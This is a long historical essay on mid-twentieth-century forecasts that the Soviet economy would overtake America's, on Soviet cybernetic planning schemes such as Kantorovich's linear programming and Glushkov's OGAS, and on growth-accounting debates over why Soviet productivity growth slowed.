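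He was right that planners should not be blamed for a civil war that ended before the first five-year plan, but that did not make the 1950s the right guide to the 1960s and 1970s. The choice of period changes the predicted overtaking year by about four decades. Bergson estimated that Soviet GNP grew 4.7 percent a year from 1928 to 1955 and 7.6 percent a year from 1950 to 1955. If Soviet GNP started at 45 percent of the American level in 1959, and American GNP grew 3.4 percent a year, as the CIA had assumed in 1954, the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in about 2020 at the first rate and in about 1978 at the second.

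Dulles said he considered what the Soviet Union had shown it could do under present conditions, what its leaders intended, and whether they could achieve it, rather than basing a forecast on thirty or forty years of Soviet history. He therefore looked to the Seven-Year Plan for 1959 to 1965, which called for industrial output to grow by 80 percent, or 8.8 percent a year. He thought industry could meet most of its goals. By the CIA's measure, industrial output grew only 6.7 percent a year from 1960 to 1963, but official Soviet figures were about two points higher, close to the plan's target. Dulles may have used a target set in Soviet statistics to forecast growth as measured by Western methods.

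He was much more doubtful about farming. The plan implied a rise of 55 to 60 percent in farm output, but he expected no more than 18 to 20 percent. Farm output had grown 7 percent a year from 1953 to 1958, which he attributed partly to at least two years of unusually good weather and partly to recovery from the "trough in which Stalin had left it".

Dulles did not work out how much that doubt would delay the overtaking year. His farm forecast implies annual growth of about 2.5 percent, 4.5 points below the recent rate. The CIA's 1956 paper projected that farming would make up 24 percent of GNP in 1960, so a farm slowdown of that size would take about one point off the growth of the whole economy. If the Soviet economy grew 6 percent a year instead of 7, it would overtake the American economy in about 1991 instead of about 1982.

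### Khrushchev's target and Kennedy's campaign

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made far bolder predictions than any Western forecaster. He repeatedly said that the Soviet Union would pass the United States in production per head by about 1970, and in 1961 the Communist Party put the goal of surpassing America by the end of the decade into its official programme. Dulles told Congress that visitors had seen the slogan "Even America must be surpassed" painted on cow barns.

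By the same formula, Soviet GNP would have had to grow about 7.3 points a year faster than American GNP to go from 45 percent of it in 1959 to equality in 1970. In Dulles's figures, which were on the high side, the difference was 3.5 points. Khrushchev's target was harder still, because the Soviet Union had more people and so was further behind in output per head.

Many Americans took the boasts seriously anyway. The *New York Times* praised Dulles's warnings and agreed that rapid Soviet growth seemed certain until at least 1970. The head of IBM, Thomas J. Watson Jr., called for new federal taxes, if necessary, to meet the challenge. President Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, objected to the remedy more than to the forecast. *Time* reported his complaint that a "cult of growth" would push up federal spending and set off inflation.

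In the first televised debate of the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 percent of American output and said he did not want to see it reach 60 percent, then 70, 80 and 90. If Soviet output grew 3.5 percentage points a year faster than American output, it would reach 60 percent in about nine years and 90 percent in about twenty. The CIA later estimated, in figures Trachtenberg cites, that the ratio was 58 percent in 1975 and had fallen to 55 percent by the early 1980s.

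### Samuelson's chart of 1961

Samuelson's forecast appeared as a chart in the 1961 edition of his textbook *Economics*. The chart, as described in Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006), runs from 1960 to 2000 and starts with American GNP at twice the Soviet level. Samuelson drew a range of possible growth paths for each country. By Levy and Peart's reading of the chart, Soviet GNP passes American GNP in 1984 if the Soviet economy grows at the top of its range and the American economy at the bottom, or in 1997 if both grow at the top of their ranges.

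Under the formula, catching up in 24 years from half the American level requires annual Soviet growth to exceed American growth by 0.693 ÷ 24, or 2.9 percentage points. Catching up in 37 years requires a difference of 1.9 points. The Soviet growth rate is the same in both cases, so the thirteen-year gap comes from a difference of one percentage point in the assumed American rate.

Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) says Samuelson forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American "as early as 1984 or perhaps by as late as 1997". This overstates the certainty in Samuelson's chart, because both dates assume the fastest Soviet growth he allowed for. If Soviet growth were one percentage point slower, the dates would be about 1997 and 2040. Samuelson deserves some credit for drawing a range, although a student who remembered only where the lines crossed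 would have learned little about the uncertainty. He changed the dates in later editions, and by 1980 they were 2002 and 2012.

Such forecasts rested on a theory as well as a trend. Levy and Peart argue that economists at the time had essentially one model of central planning, in which planners invest a larger share of output than a democracy would, either to build state power or to benefit future generations. If the two economies are about equally efficient, the one that invests more grows faster and eventually overtakes the other. Mises and Hayek had disputed the assumption of equal efficiency. Even setting their objection aside, raising output through investment alone takes a lot of capital. Under the CIA's 1956 formula, almost five times as much industrial capital raises industrial output by only 88 percent if nothing else changes.

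### Why the 1950s were a poor guide

Some of the growth in the 1950s came from one-time gains. Repairing a damaged factory usually costs much less than building a new one, so a country recovering from a war can grow unusually fast until the repairs are finished. It is hard to say how much of this growth was left after 1950, when Dulles considered reconstruction complete. But CIA analysts who studied industrial productivity in 1964 listed postwar recovery among the gains that would not recur. Farming rebounded later, after Stalin's death in 1953.

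Newly ploughed land also raised farm output. Under Khrushchev's "new lands" programme, Soviet farmers ploughed 30 million hectares in less than two years, mostly in Kazakhstan, Siberia and the southern Urals. That was 25 percent more land than American farmers sowed with wheat in 1955. The first harvest, in 1954, was excellent, at about 1.05 tonnes of grain per hectare. In 1955 drought cut the yield to 0.43 tonnes.

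Despite the good year, CIA analysts concluded in a 1956 study, which Noren also reprints, that the new lands would produce 8 to 12 million tonnes a year. Khrushchev was expecting at least 33 million. The analysts used sixteen years of wheat yields from the same regions to estimate a long-run average of about 0.6 tonnes per hectare, while Khrushchev's targets implied 1.1 tonnes. They also compared the programme with the Canadian prairies, where farmers left much more land fallow. Most of the better soil, they noted, had already been under cultivation in 1953, so little good land was left to plough.

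The rapid growth in Soviet farm output did not last. Output rose 70 percent between 1950 and 1965, but Noren reports that two-thirds of the increase came in the five years from 1954 to 1958. Output per head was lower in 1965 than in 1958.

American growth in the late 1950s was unusual too. By Trachtenberg's figures, the American economy grew only 2.8 percent a year in Eisenhower's second term, from 1957 to 1961, and then 5.7 percent a year over the next four years. If Soviet GNP grows 7 percent a year, catching up takes more than three times as long at the later American rate as at the earlier one. Forecasters in 1959 could not have known that American growth was about to speed up, but they could have seen that a recession was a poor baseline for a forecast. Using the boom of the early 1960s as the baseline would have led them to overstate American growth instead.

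### The slowdown and the announcement of January 1964

In January 1964 the CIA announced that Soviet growth had dropped from between 6 and 10 percent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to brief the NATO allies. After the story had appeared in the *New York Times*, the agency held a formal press conference, which intelligence services rarely do.

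According to Noren, reporters seemed less interested in the Soviet economy than in why the CIA was talking about it. They had some reason to ask, since the front-page headline in the *Times* on 9 January was "U.S. Will Cite Lag in Soviet Growth to Deter Credits" (loans to Moscow). The cartoonist Herblock drew the agency as a street peddler of "hot statistics".

The numbers were sound enough, but two years were an even worse basis for a forecast than the 1950s had been. Bad weather had ruined harvests, which accounted for a large part of the drop. Growth recovered somewhat afterwards, and one estimate at the time put it at about 4 percent a year for the early 1960s. But weather could not explain the whole drop, because industrial growth had also fallen by almost two percentage points since the late 1950s.

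The Soviet Union was still catching up, but very slowly. In 1970 the CIA estimated that Soviet GNP had risen from about 48 percent of American GNP in 1961 to about 51 percent in 1969, which means it grew less than 0.8 percentage points a year faster. At that pace it would overtake American GNP in about 2058, much closer to the date implied by the 1954 projection than to either of Samuelson's dates.

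Most specialists had expected Soviet growth to slow, but not so quickly. In June 1960 the *New York Times* reported a CIA forecast that Soviet output would grow 80 percent in the next decade, or about 6 percent a year, below the 7 percent Dulles had reported for the 1950s. One specialist wrote in 1966 that the suddenness of the change, "like a horse going lame", had surprised many analysts, himself included.

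## Forecasts that computers would make planning win, 1961 to 1975

In February 1964, a month after announcing that Soviet economic growth had slowed, the CIA circulated a secret report on Soviet plans for a computerized "Unified Information Net" to about a hundred people across the American government. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts the episode in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). While the agency's economists were measuring a slowdown that had already happened, its scientific analysts were predicting that computers would let Soviet planners run the economy far better. That prediction is the closest historical precedent for the claim that AI will make centralized economies win.

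### Kantorovich and the prices inside a plan

The mathematics behind the Soviet hopes began with a problem at a plywood trust. In 1937 its engineers asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young Leningrad mathematician, how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines to get the most peeled wood while keeping the kinds in fixed proportions. His method became known as linear programming. It finds the best plan within a set of limits, provided output rises in proportion to the machine time and materials used.

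Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, explains it with an example of two machines that peel two kinds of wood, here called pine and birch. Suppose the factory needs equal amounts of each. In one shift, machine A can peel 10 units of either wood, and machine B can peel 20 units of pine or 40 of birch. If each machine peeled equal amounts of both, the factory would get about 18 units of each. In the best plan, machine A peels only pine, and machine B spends half the shift on each wood. That gives 20 units of pine (10 from each machine) and 20 of birch.

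The plan also contains prices. To get one more unit of pine, the factory must give up two units of birch on machine B, so pine is worth twice as much as birch. Kantorovich called such values "resolving multipliers", and economists now usually call them shadow prices. If birch has a price of 1 and pine a price of 2, a manager who maximizes the value of machine A's output will choose pine, which earns 20 a shift instead of 10. Machine B earns 40 a shift on either wood, so its manager still needs instructions on how to split the shift.

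The machines also get prices, with a shift on machine A worth 20 and a shift on machine B worth 40. A planner with money for one more machine can see that another B would raise output twice as much as another A, although nobody has ever bought or sold either.

This is a partial answer to Mises, who had argued that a state owning all the machines could not put prices on them. The planner still has to know what each machine can do and decide in advance that the factory needs equal amounts of the two woods. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that Kantorovich avoided the question of what goods are worth to people by assuming that planners had already fixed the mix of goods.

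Kantorovich soon imagined extending his method from plywood to the whole country, according to *Programming the USSR*, a study of his career. He wrote to Gosplan proposing that it reform its prices, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. In 1943 he gave up economics because it had become dangerous. His method still got him into trouble when a Leningrad factory that made railway cars used it to halve its scrap metal. This left nearby steel plants short of scrap, and party officials summoned Kantorovich on suspicion of sabotage. The military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme.

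The Soviet authorities let Kantorovich publish his main book on planning in 1959, and he shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. Gardner reports that even in the 1970s, Soviet planners used Kantorovich's methods mostly for transport and similar problems.

### The Party Program and Glushkov's network

Kantorovich's return coincided with a sudden fashion for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in the 1940s. The Soviet press had at first denounced it. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, quotes a Soviet dictionary of philosophy that still called it a "reactionary pseudoscience" in 1954. In its new program of 1961, the Communist Party named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism and said that computers would be "widely applied" in planning, accounting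 and management.

In 1962 Aksel Berg, an admiral who chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, went further and predicted that computers would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control". He gave no date.

Engineers had more definite plans. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who ran the Defence Ministry's computer centre, proposed that a network of military computers should also manage the civilian economy. His report criticized the ministry for neglecting computers. He lost his job and his party membership, according to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010).

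Viktor Glushkov, the leading figure at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea, and he had better connections. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told him to design a computerized system for managing the economy. Glushkov spent a week studying the Central Statistical Department and visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963. He found statisticians and planners still using mechanical calculators from 1939.

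Glushkov's draft called for nearly a hundred large computer centres in the main industrial cities, linked by high-capacity lines. About 20,000 smaller centres in enterprises and ministries would send them data. Officials anywhere in the network could retrieve data from any other part of it after an automatic identity check, and mathematical models would use the data to plan production. The scheme later became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. Glushkov also wanted electronic money, but dropped it from the plan when the president of the Academy warned that it would cause controversy.

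Glushkov estimated that over fifteen years the system would cost 20 billion roubles and bring in at least 100 billion. He predicted that the first 5 billion spent would pay for itself within five years. These are an advocate's figures, from memoirs he dictated in hospital in January 1982. The system was never built, so nobody could check the predicted return.

### Lange's computer

Oskar Lange made the boldest theoretical claim, in an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He returned to his 1936 scheme for finding prices by trial and error and wrote that he could now answer his critics much more simply: "so what's the trouble?" He claimed that planners could put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second.

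Lange saw the market as an old, slow computer. It solves the equations through rounds of price changes, which take a long time, can overshoot into booms and slumps, and may never settle. Each change also makes some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist. An electronic computer could make the same corrections without anyone trading at the wrong prices.

He wanted to keep some markets, because some problems might be too big for any computer or too expensive to solve on one, and socialist countries already had working markets in consumer goods. But he thought computers could guide long-term investment in a way markets never had. Current prices reflect current conditions, and a large investment changes those conditions. A country that starts making televisions creates a demand for them that no earlier price could have shown. Planners could instead choose a goal, such as the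 fastest growth of national income over a given period, and have a computer calculate the shadow prices that would apply in future years.

Lange was answering the objection that nobody could solve the equations. Hayek's later objection, that nobody has the data to write them down, applies no matter how fast the computer is. Lange also gave no estimate of how many equations a whole economy would need.

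### Ford, Schlesinger and the White House panel

John J. Ford, who headed a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics, was the person in Washington most worried about it. On 15 October 1962 Ford briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. News that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba interrupted the briefing.

Two days later, Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He claimed that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the cold war through cybernetics, while the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy.

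On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology", in which "self-teaching computers" managed whole enterprises or groups of industries through automatic feedback. He concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner knew the field well, having headed electrical engineering at MIT, where Wiener taught. He thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme". His panel, which included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz and the mathematician John Tukey, met several times in 1963.

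Arrow had already written in a letter of November 1962 that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research that American corporations were doing. The Soviets collected an enormous amount of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. He thought that better information would improve economic policy much more than computers would, and that computers might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

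Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part, later recalled that the panel had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". He added that if the panel had reported a real danger, American AI research would have received all the money it could use for years. The experts therefore had a reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes their scepticism more convincing.

The panel stopped work after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. In 1964 Wiesner visited the Soviet Union, where the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

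Ford was not persuaded, and at a conference in November 1964 he predicted that new information techniques in government might become the field of "a new kind of international competition during the next 15 years". An American air force commander took up the warning, fearing that a computerized command centre in Moscow might one day impose its system on the United States.

### The CIA on Soviet artificial intelligence

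In July 1964 the CIA (1964) completed *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which explained that decision-making machines could help people make choices with incomplete information, or handle information that was complete but far too plentiful for them. The CIA's analysts thought that managing an economy increasingly required choices with incomplete information that were too hard for people.

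They then wrote that if AI greatly improved decisions about the economy or national strategy, it would make "a strong contribution to a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one". They did not explain why a monolithic system would benefit more than any other. Presumably they meant that a government that already makes most economic decisions can use a better decision-making machine in more places, much as Harari would argue in 2018. They also admitted that nobody could yet evaluate the field's potential.

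The analysts were more confident about the Soviet research itself, which they judged about as advanced as American work and expected to progress at least as fast. They called important theoretical results within five years "highly probable" and thought Soviet engineers would probably be able to turn the theories into equipment.

The forecast about theory held up reasonably well, but the one about equipment did not. By 1966 the CIA was crediting Soviet mathematicians with a notable method for teaching machines to sort patterns into classes. But in *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), CIA analysts conceded that the Soviet Union was weak in computers and data processing, and blamed factories that could not produce what Soviet scientists knew how to design.

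### Publications and policy

The 1964 report on AI relied chiefly on openly published Soviet books and articles, which were good evidence of what Soviet scientists were thinking about but much weaker evidence of what the government had decided to do. The analysts nevertheless took the "unusual freedom of open discussion" in the field as a sign of how much the regime valued it, although a government can let scientists debate whether machines think without giving them computers.

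Gerovitch finds the same confusion throughout the CIA's work on cybernetics. Ford's task force reported that Soviet policy makers had taken up cybernetic methods "on an unprecedented scale". But officials doubted that computers could transform economic management, and many had reason to fear such a change. The promises came from scientists who wanted money and reform and were writing to persuade their own government.

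The Party Program officially backed their hopes, so the analysts were not inventing a policy. But the program only set out aims, one of which was to surpass America within the decade. CIA economists had handled such promises better in 1956, when they checked Khrushchev's grain targets against past harvests. A similar check on cybernetics would have meant counting working computers and finding out whether any of them exchanged economic data.

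The agency did count computer centres. In the 1966 report, analysts identified 350 that "might become nodes" in the "nervous system" of the Soviet government, up from 240 a year earlier. A footnote gives the increase as the number "built or identified" in 1965, so some of the additional centres may have been older ones that analysts had only just found. The analysts also acknowledged that work on the network was at an early stage.

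According to Gerovitch, a "computer centre" rarely had more than one machine, and none of the centres belonged to a network. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers. CIA analysts had reported in 1964 that architects were designing the system's headquarters for a site already chosen in Moscow. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to design the system, was working in a few crowded rooms without a computer.

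The institute received its first computer in 1967, the year Lange's essay appeared. It was a Ural-14B, a slow and unreliable machine with a small memory. The institute had to install it in a local high school, and its own new building was not ready until the mid-1970s. The staff linked the Ural to a more powerful computer at their Leningrad branch to run a few experimental simulations, and this link was the institute's first network.

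Individual factories made more progress. Between 1965 and 1967 a team from Glushkov's institute installed a computerized management system at a television factory in Lvov, and other enterprises later adopted similar ones. Schlesinger was right that Soviet computers would help manage production, but he had expected them to run entire groups of industries by 1970.

### The fate of OGAS

Glushkov's plan for a computer network met opposition as soon as he submitted it. The commission that reviewed it cut all the economic models and kept only the network. Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Department, argued that his department already gave the government the information it needed. In November 1964 the government gave the plan to his department to rework.

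Starovsky's staff spent two years counting the reports and letters that reached two remote branches. They concluded that each branch needed a computer capable of about 2,000 operations a second, a small fraction of the best new Soviet machine's speed of up to a million. They had worked out how to process the existing paperwork, while Glushkov wanted to change how planners used information. Another commission rejected their version, and Gosplan took over. By 1968 it had decided to let each ministry build its own system, assuming the systems would eventually merge.

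News of ARPANET, the American computer network that preceded the internet, revived the plan. Glushkov went to the Kremlin on 1 October 1970 to present it to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. Brezhnev and Kosygin, by then prime minister, were both away. Glushkov recalled that the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, told the meeting about a poultry farm where a computer switched on music whenever a hen laid an egg. Garbuzov said the country should automate its poultry farms before considering a national system.

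The Politburo approved a reduced version that again left out the economic models. It created a department within an existing state committee instead of the powerful new committee Glushkov wanted. Glushkov warned that by the second half of the 1970s the economy would be in such trouble that the leadership would have to return to the question. Growth did fall, but that does not show that OGAS would have prevented it.

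Glushkov's account makes his opponents sound more foolish than they probably were. Some economists told Kosygin that reforming economic management would bring in more money and cost only the paper for the decree. That was a serious argument against spending 20 billion roubles on a project that Glushkov himself called more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He also suspected the CIA of spreading the idea that computers were a passing fad, although its analysts had spent years warning Washington of the opposite.

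Every attempt to build a nationwide Soviet computer network between 1959 and 1989 failed, as Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation*. State control alone does not explain this, since Peters credits ARPANET's success partly to well-managed government subsidies. The forecasters were wrong about what the Soviet government would do, but because OGAS never ran, Lange's claim about how well a computer could plan the economy was not tested.

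### Which obstacles better computing could remove

Technology removes the shortage of computers more completely than any other obstacle to planning. Soviet planners in 1967 could not have run a national model on the machines they had, and an ordinary laptop today is far more powerful than all of those machines combined.

The size of the planning problem is harder to judge. Shalizi starts from an estimate that the Soviet economy had 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a linear programming problem with about that many variables in a few minutes. But planners have to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow. With a thousand locations, the number of variables rises from 12 million to 12 billion.

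For the best general methods, the guaranteed upper limit on computing time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A problem with a thousand times as many variables can therefore take about 30 billion times as long. A computer that handled 12 million variables in one second could need about a thousand years for 12 billion. As far as anyone knows, calculating only the prices and leaving managers to do the rest is no easier.

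The thousand-year estimate is best read as a warning, because the formula describes the worst case. For 12 million variables, it gives about 6 × 10^24 operations, which would take a computer doing 100 billion operations a second nearly two million years. Yet commercial programs were finishing in minutes. Practical problems are evidently much easier than the worst case, probably because each product depends directly on only a few others. A planning problem might be easier too, although Shalizi points out that every industry competes for the same labour, so planners cannot simply split the economy into separate pieces.

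Fixed costs create a different difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and an aircraft whether it carries two passengers or a hundred. Kantorovich's linear method allows fractional quantities, but planners cannot order half a flight. No general method reliably solves large problems with whole-number choices like this, so faster computers help less with them than with linear problems.

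False inputs would spoil a plan even if the computer made no mistakes. Suppose the manager of machine B wants an easy target and reports that it can peel only 20 units of birch a shift instead of 40. The computer will then price the two woods equally and plan for 15 units of each instead of 20, so the factory will lose a quarter of its output.

Better computing could catch some of these errors, for instance by comparing machine B with similar machines elsewhere. It could also save labour. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on Soviet planning, quotes a researcher who spent 90 percent of his time cleaning data and 10 percent modelling. But spare capacity is hard to detect when every manager has the same reason to hide it. Shalizi sees no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners, and Gardner notes that Kantorovich's followers never dealt with the information problems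 of Soviet planning.

Better computing could not remove bureaucratic resistance, and might have increased it, because a network that let the centre see everything threatened anyone whose power depended on controlling information. Glushkov later learned that Garbuzov had turned Kosygin against the proposed state committee by warning that the Party would use it to monitor Kosygin's decisions. The Defence Ministry also refused when economists asked to share the military's network. It replied that it was getting all the money it asked for while the economists were getting none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

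During the 1970s the government put many more computers into economic management but left the ministries in charge of them. Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) describes how each ministry guarded its data and built a system incompatible with the others. He writes that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. An increase that large suggests that the definition of a document also changed. But the new systems had not simplified decisions, and a factory manager had to collect more than sixty signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

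## Why Soviet growth slowed: the explanations and their tests

Soviet GNP grew 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s but only 2.0 percent by the early 1980s. Inefficient planning alone does not explain the slowdown, because the system that demanded sixty signatures for a flat iron had been inefficient in the 1950s too. Economists have blamed planners for stifling innovation, buying more machines than the country had workers to run, investing in exhausted mines and old factories, and giving too much to the military. Another possibility is that much of the fast growth was recovery from the war, which had to end. A forecaster has to choose among these explanations because they imply different rates of future growth.

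### Inputs and efficiency

Growth accounting splits output growth into a part that comes from adding labour and capital and a part that comes from using them better. Economists multiply each input's growth rate by a weight, add the results and subtract the total from output growth. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of input.

In a market economy, the weights come from the shares of national income that go to workers and to the owners of capital and land. Soviet accounts recorded no comparable return on capital, so Western economists had to assume one, most often 12 percent a year. Ofer reports that Bergson used weights of 0.62 for labour, 0.33 for capital and 0.05 for land. In the 1950s labour grew 1.2 percent a year, capital 9.5 percent and cultivated land 3.3 percent. Combined inputs therefore grew 0.62 × 1.2 + 0.33 × 9.5 + 0.05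 × 3.3 = 4.0 percent a year. GNP grew 5.7 percent a year, and the remaining 1.7 percentage points count as TFP growth.

The table gives Ofer's figures for average annual growth in percent. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Period | GNP | Labour | Capital | Combined inputs | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
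| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Soviet GNP growth fell by 3.7 percentage points between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Slower growth of inputs accounts for 1.5 points and slower TFP growth for 2.1. Economists call growth that comes mainly from added inputs extensive growth. Ofer estimates that inputs accounted for 76 percent of Soviet growth from 1928 to 1985, and all of it after 1970.

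Estimates of TFP growth depend on the weights assumed for each input. The CIA gave capital a weight of 0.41, and since capital was the fastest-growing input, its estimates came out about half a percentage point lower than Bergson's. Assuming a 6 percent return on capital instead of 12 percent gives capital less weight and raises estimated TFP growth in the 1960s by more than half a point, but TFP growth still declines under each of these assumptions.

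Bergson also tried to separate technological progress from everything else in the remainder. He looked only at the sectors that produce goods, leaving out most services, and removed the effects of better schooling, poorer farmland, bad weather and the movement of workers from farms to more productive jobs. This left technological progress of 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s, 1.0 percent in the 1960s and 0.2 percent from 1970 to 1975.

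### Why capital could not keep outgrowing output

Until 1975 the Soviet capital stock doubled every eight or nine years, much faster than output. As Ofer points out, a country can keep this up only by investing an ever larger share of what it produces. The reason is arithmetic:

growth of capital = (investment share ÷ years of output that the capital stock is worth) − depreciation rate.

Suppose the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, 3 percent of it wears out each year, and the country invests 28 percent of output. Investment adds 28 ÷ 2.5 = 11.2 percent to the stock each year, so after depreciation capital grows 8.2 percent. If output grows only 5 percent a year, the stock will eventually be worth 3 years of output, and the same investment share will then make it grow only 6.3 percent. As the stock approaches 3.5 years of output, its growth falls towards 5 percent, the same rate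 as output. Keeping capital growing at 8.2 percent would then require investing 39 percent of output.

Ofer puts the Soviet investment share at a fairly steady 27 to 29 percent from about 1960. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) uses figures that keep rising, from 22 percent in 1950 to 35 percent in 1989. On either account, the share did not rise fast enough to sustain capital growth, which slowed from 9.5 percent a year to 6.3 percent.

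The supply of new workers was also running out. The state had already brought nearly everyone into work, including most women. In 1980 the Soviet workforce equalled 86.6 percent of the population aged 15 to 64, compared with 70.9 percent in the United States. After that, employment could grow only about as fast as the population, and birth rates had fallen sharply. Most of the remaining labour force growth was in the Muslim republics, far from most industry.

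Economists largely agree on this part of the slowdown. Their disagreement is about the fall in TFP growth, and whether it happened at all.

### Planning and innovation

Most specialists attributed the fall in TFP growth to the planning system's failure to innovate. Berliner, who had studied Soviet managers in the 1950s, argued in 1976 that enterprises avoided new products and processes "as the devil shies away from incense", in Brezhnev's phrase, because innovation was not worthwhile for them.

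Managers already had a reason to be cautious about retooling, since it could make them miss the year's output target. Berliner added that separate institutes did most of the research and seldom got their projects from the factories that would have to use the results. The pricing rules for new models also gave most of the gain to the customer, so the enterprise that had developed them earned little. Moving researchers into the factories did not solve the problem, because short-staffed managers assigned them to current production. Glavneftemash, which made two-thirds of the country's oilfield equipment, switched its research facilities to current production when demand for drilling rigs rose.

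Allen accepts much of this but doubts that it explains the slowdown. Soviet research institutes and bonus rules had existed for decades and did not change around 1970, when TFP growth stopped. Some enterprises also innovated without much reward. Cement trade journals describe many experiments at ordinary plants, such as trials of better heat exchangers and redesigned chimneys.

The timing objection is weaker if the same institutions did more harm as the economy developed. Ofer gives two reasons to think so. First, planners had an easier job when the economy made a few basic products, and the information they needed grew much faster than output. Second, the Soviet Union had grown by copying Western technology, which became harder once it had copied the easiest technologies. But both processes are gradual, so they fit a slow decline in TFP growth better than a sudden stop in 1970.

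### Too many machines for each worker

In *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution* (1970), the American economist Martin Weitzman questioned whether TFP growth had fallen. Bergson's method assumes that capital can replace labour fairly easily. If it can't, a country that keeps adding machines will get less and less output from each new one, even if its technology improves as fast as ever.

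The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labour. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital, it is the percentage by which firms minimizing their costs would raise capital per worker. Bergson's fixed weights amount to a Cobb-Douglas production function, the type the CIA had used in 1956:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is efficiency (TFP) and α is the weight on capital. The elasticity in this function is always 1. Weitzman used a more general function, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) that can take other values:

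Y = A × [δK^(−ρ) + (1 − δ)L^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

Here δ sets the weight on capital, and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 + ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Weitzman fitted the function to data on Soviet industry and found an elasticity of about 0.4 and steady technological progress of about 2 percent a year.

The difference between 1 and 0.4 is large. Suppose capital and labour start with equal weights, and the country keeps doubling capital per worker without becoming more efficient.

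| Capital per worker | Output per worker, elasticity 1 | Output per worker, elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.54 |

With an elasticity of 1, every doubling of capital raises output by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.4, the first three doublings raise it by 30, 13 and 5 percent, and no amount of capital can raise output per worker by more than 59 percent. A factory with one lathe per machinist gains something from a second lathe for each, but very little from an eighth. The number of workers sets the limit, so it would rise if AI could also supply labour.

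The same example shows how an economist could mistake scarce labour for poor innovation. At the start, a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by 0.5 percent. After two doublings, the same increase raises it by only 0.11 percent. If capital is growing 8 percent a year, its contribution to growth has fallen from 4 percentage points to 0.9. An economist who still uses a weight of 0.5 will expect 4 points and record the missing 3.1 as a fall in TFP growth.

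Weitzman later argued that Bergson's version was also implausible on its face, because it required efficiency growth in industry to have collapsed just as planners began giving far more attention to efficiency. He found this "a bit difficult to absorb in its entirety".

Bergson replied that a low elasticity had some equally implausible implications. In such estimates, the return on industrial capital fell from between 38 and 199 percent a year in 1950 to 6 percent in 1969. Ofer thought a fall was reasonable, but not one so steep.

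Bergson nevertheless recalculated his own figures with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, TFP growth in the goods-producing sectors, before his adjustments for schooling and other factors, had fallen from 3.6 percent in the 1950s to 0.3 percent in 1970–75. With an elasticity of 0.5, it fell from 1.4 to 0.5 percent, so the lower elasticity removed most of the decline but not all of it.

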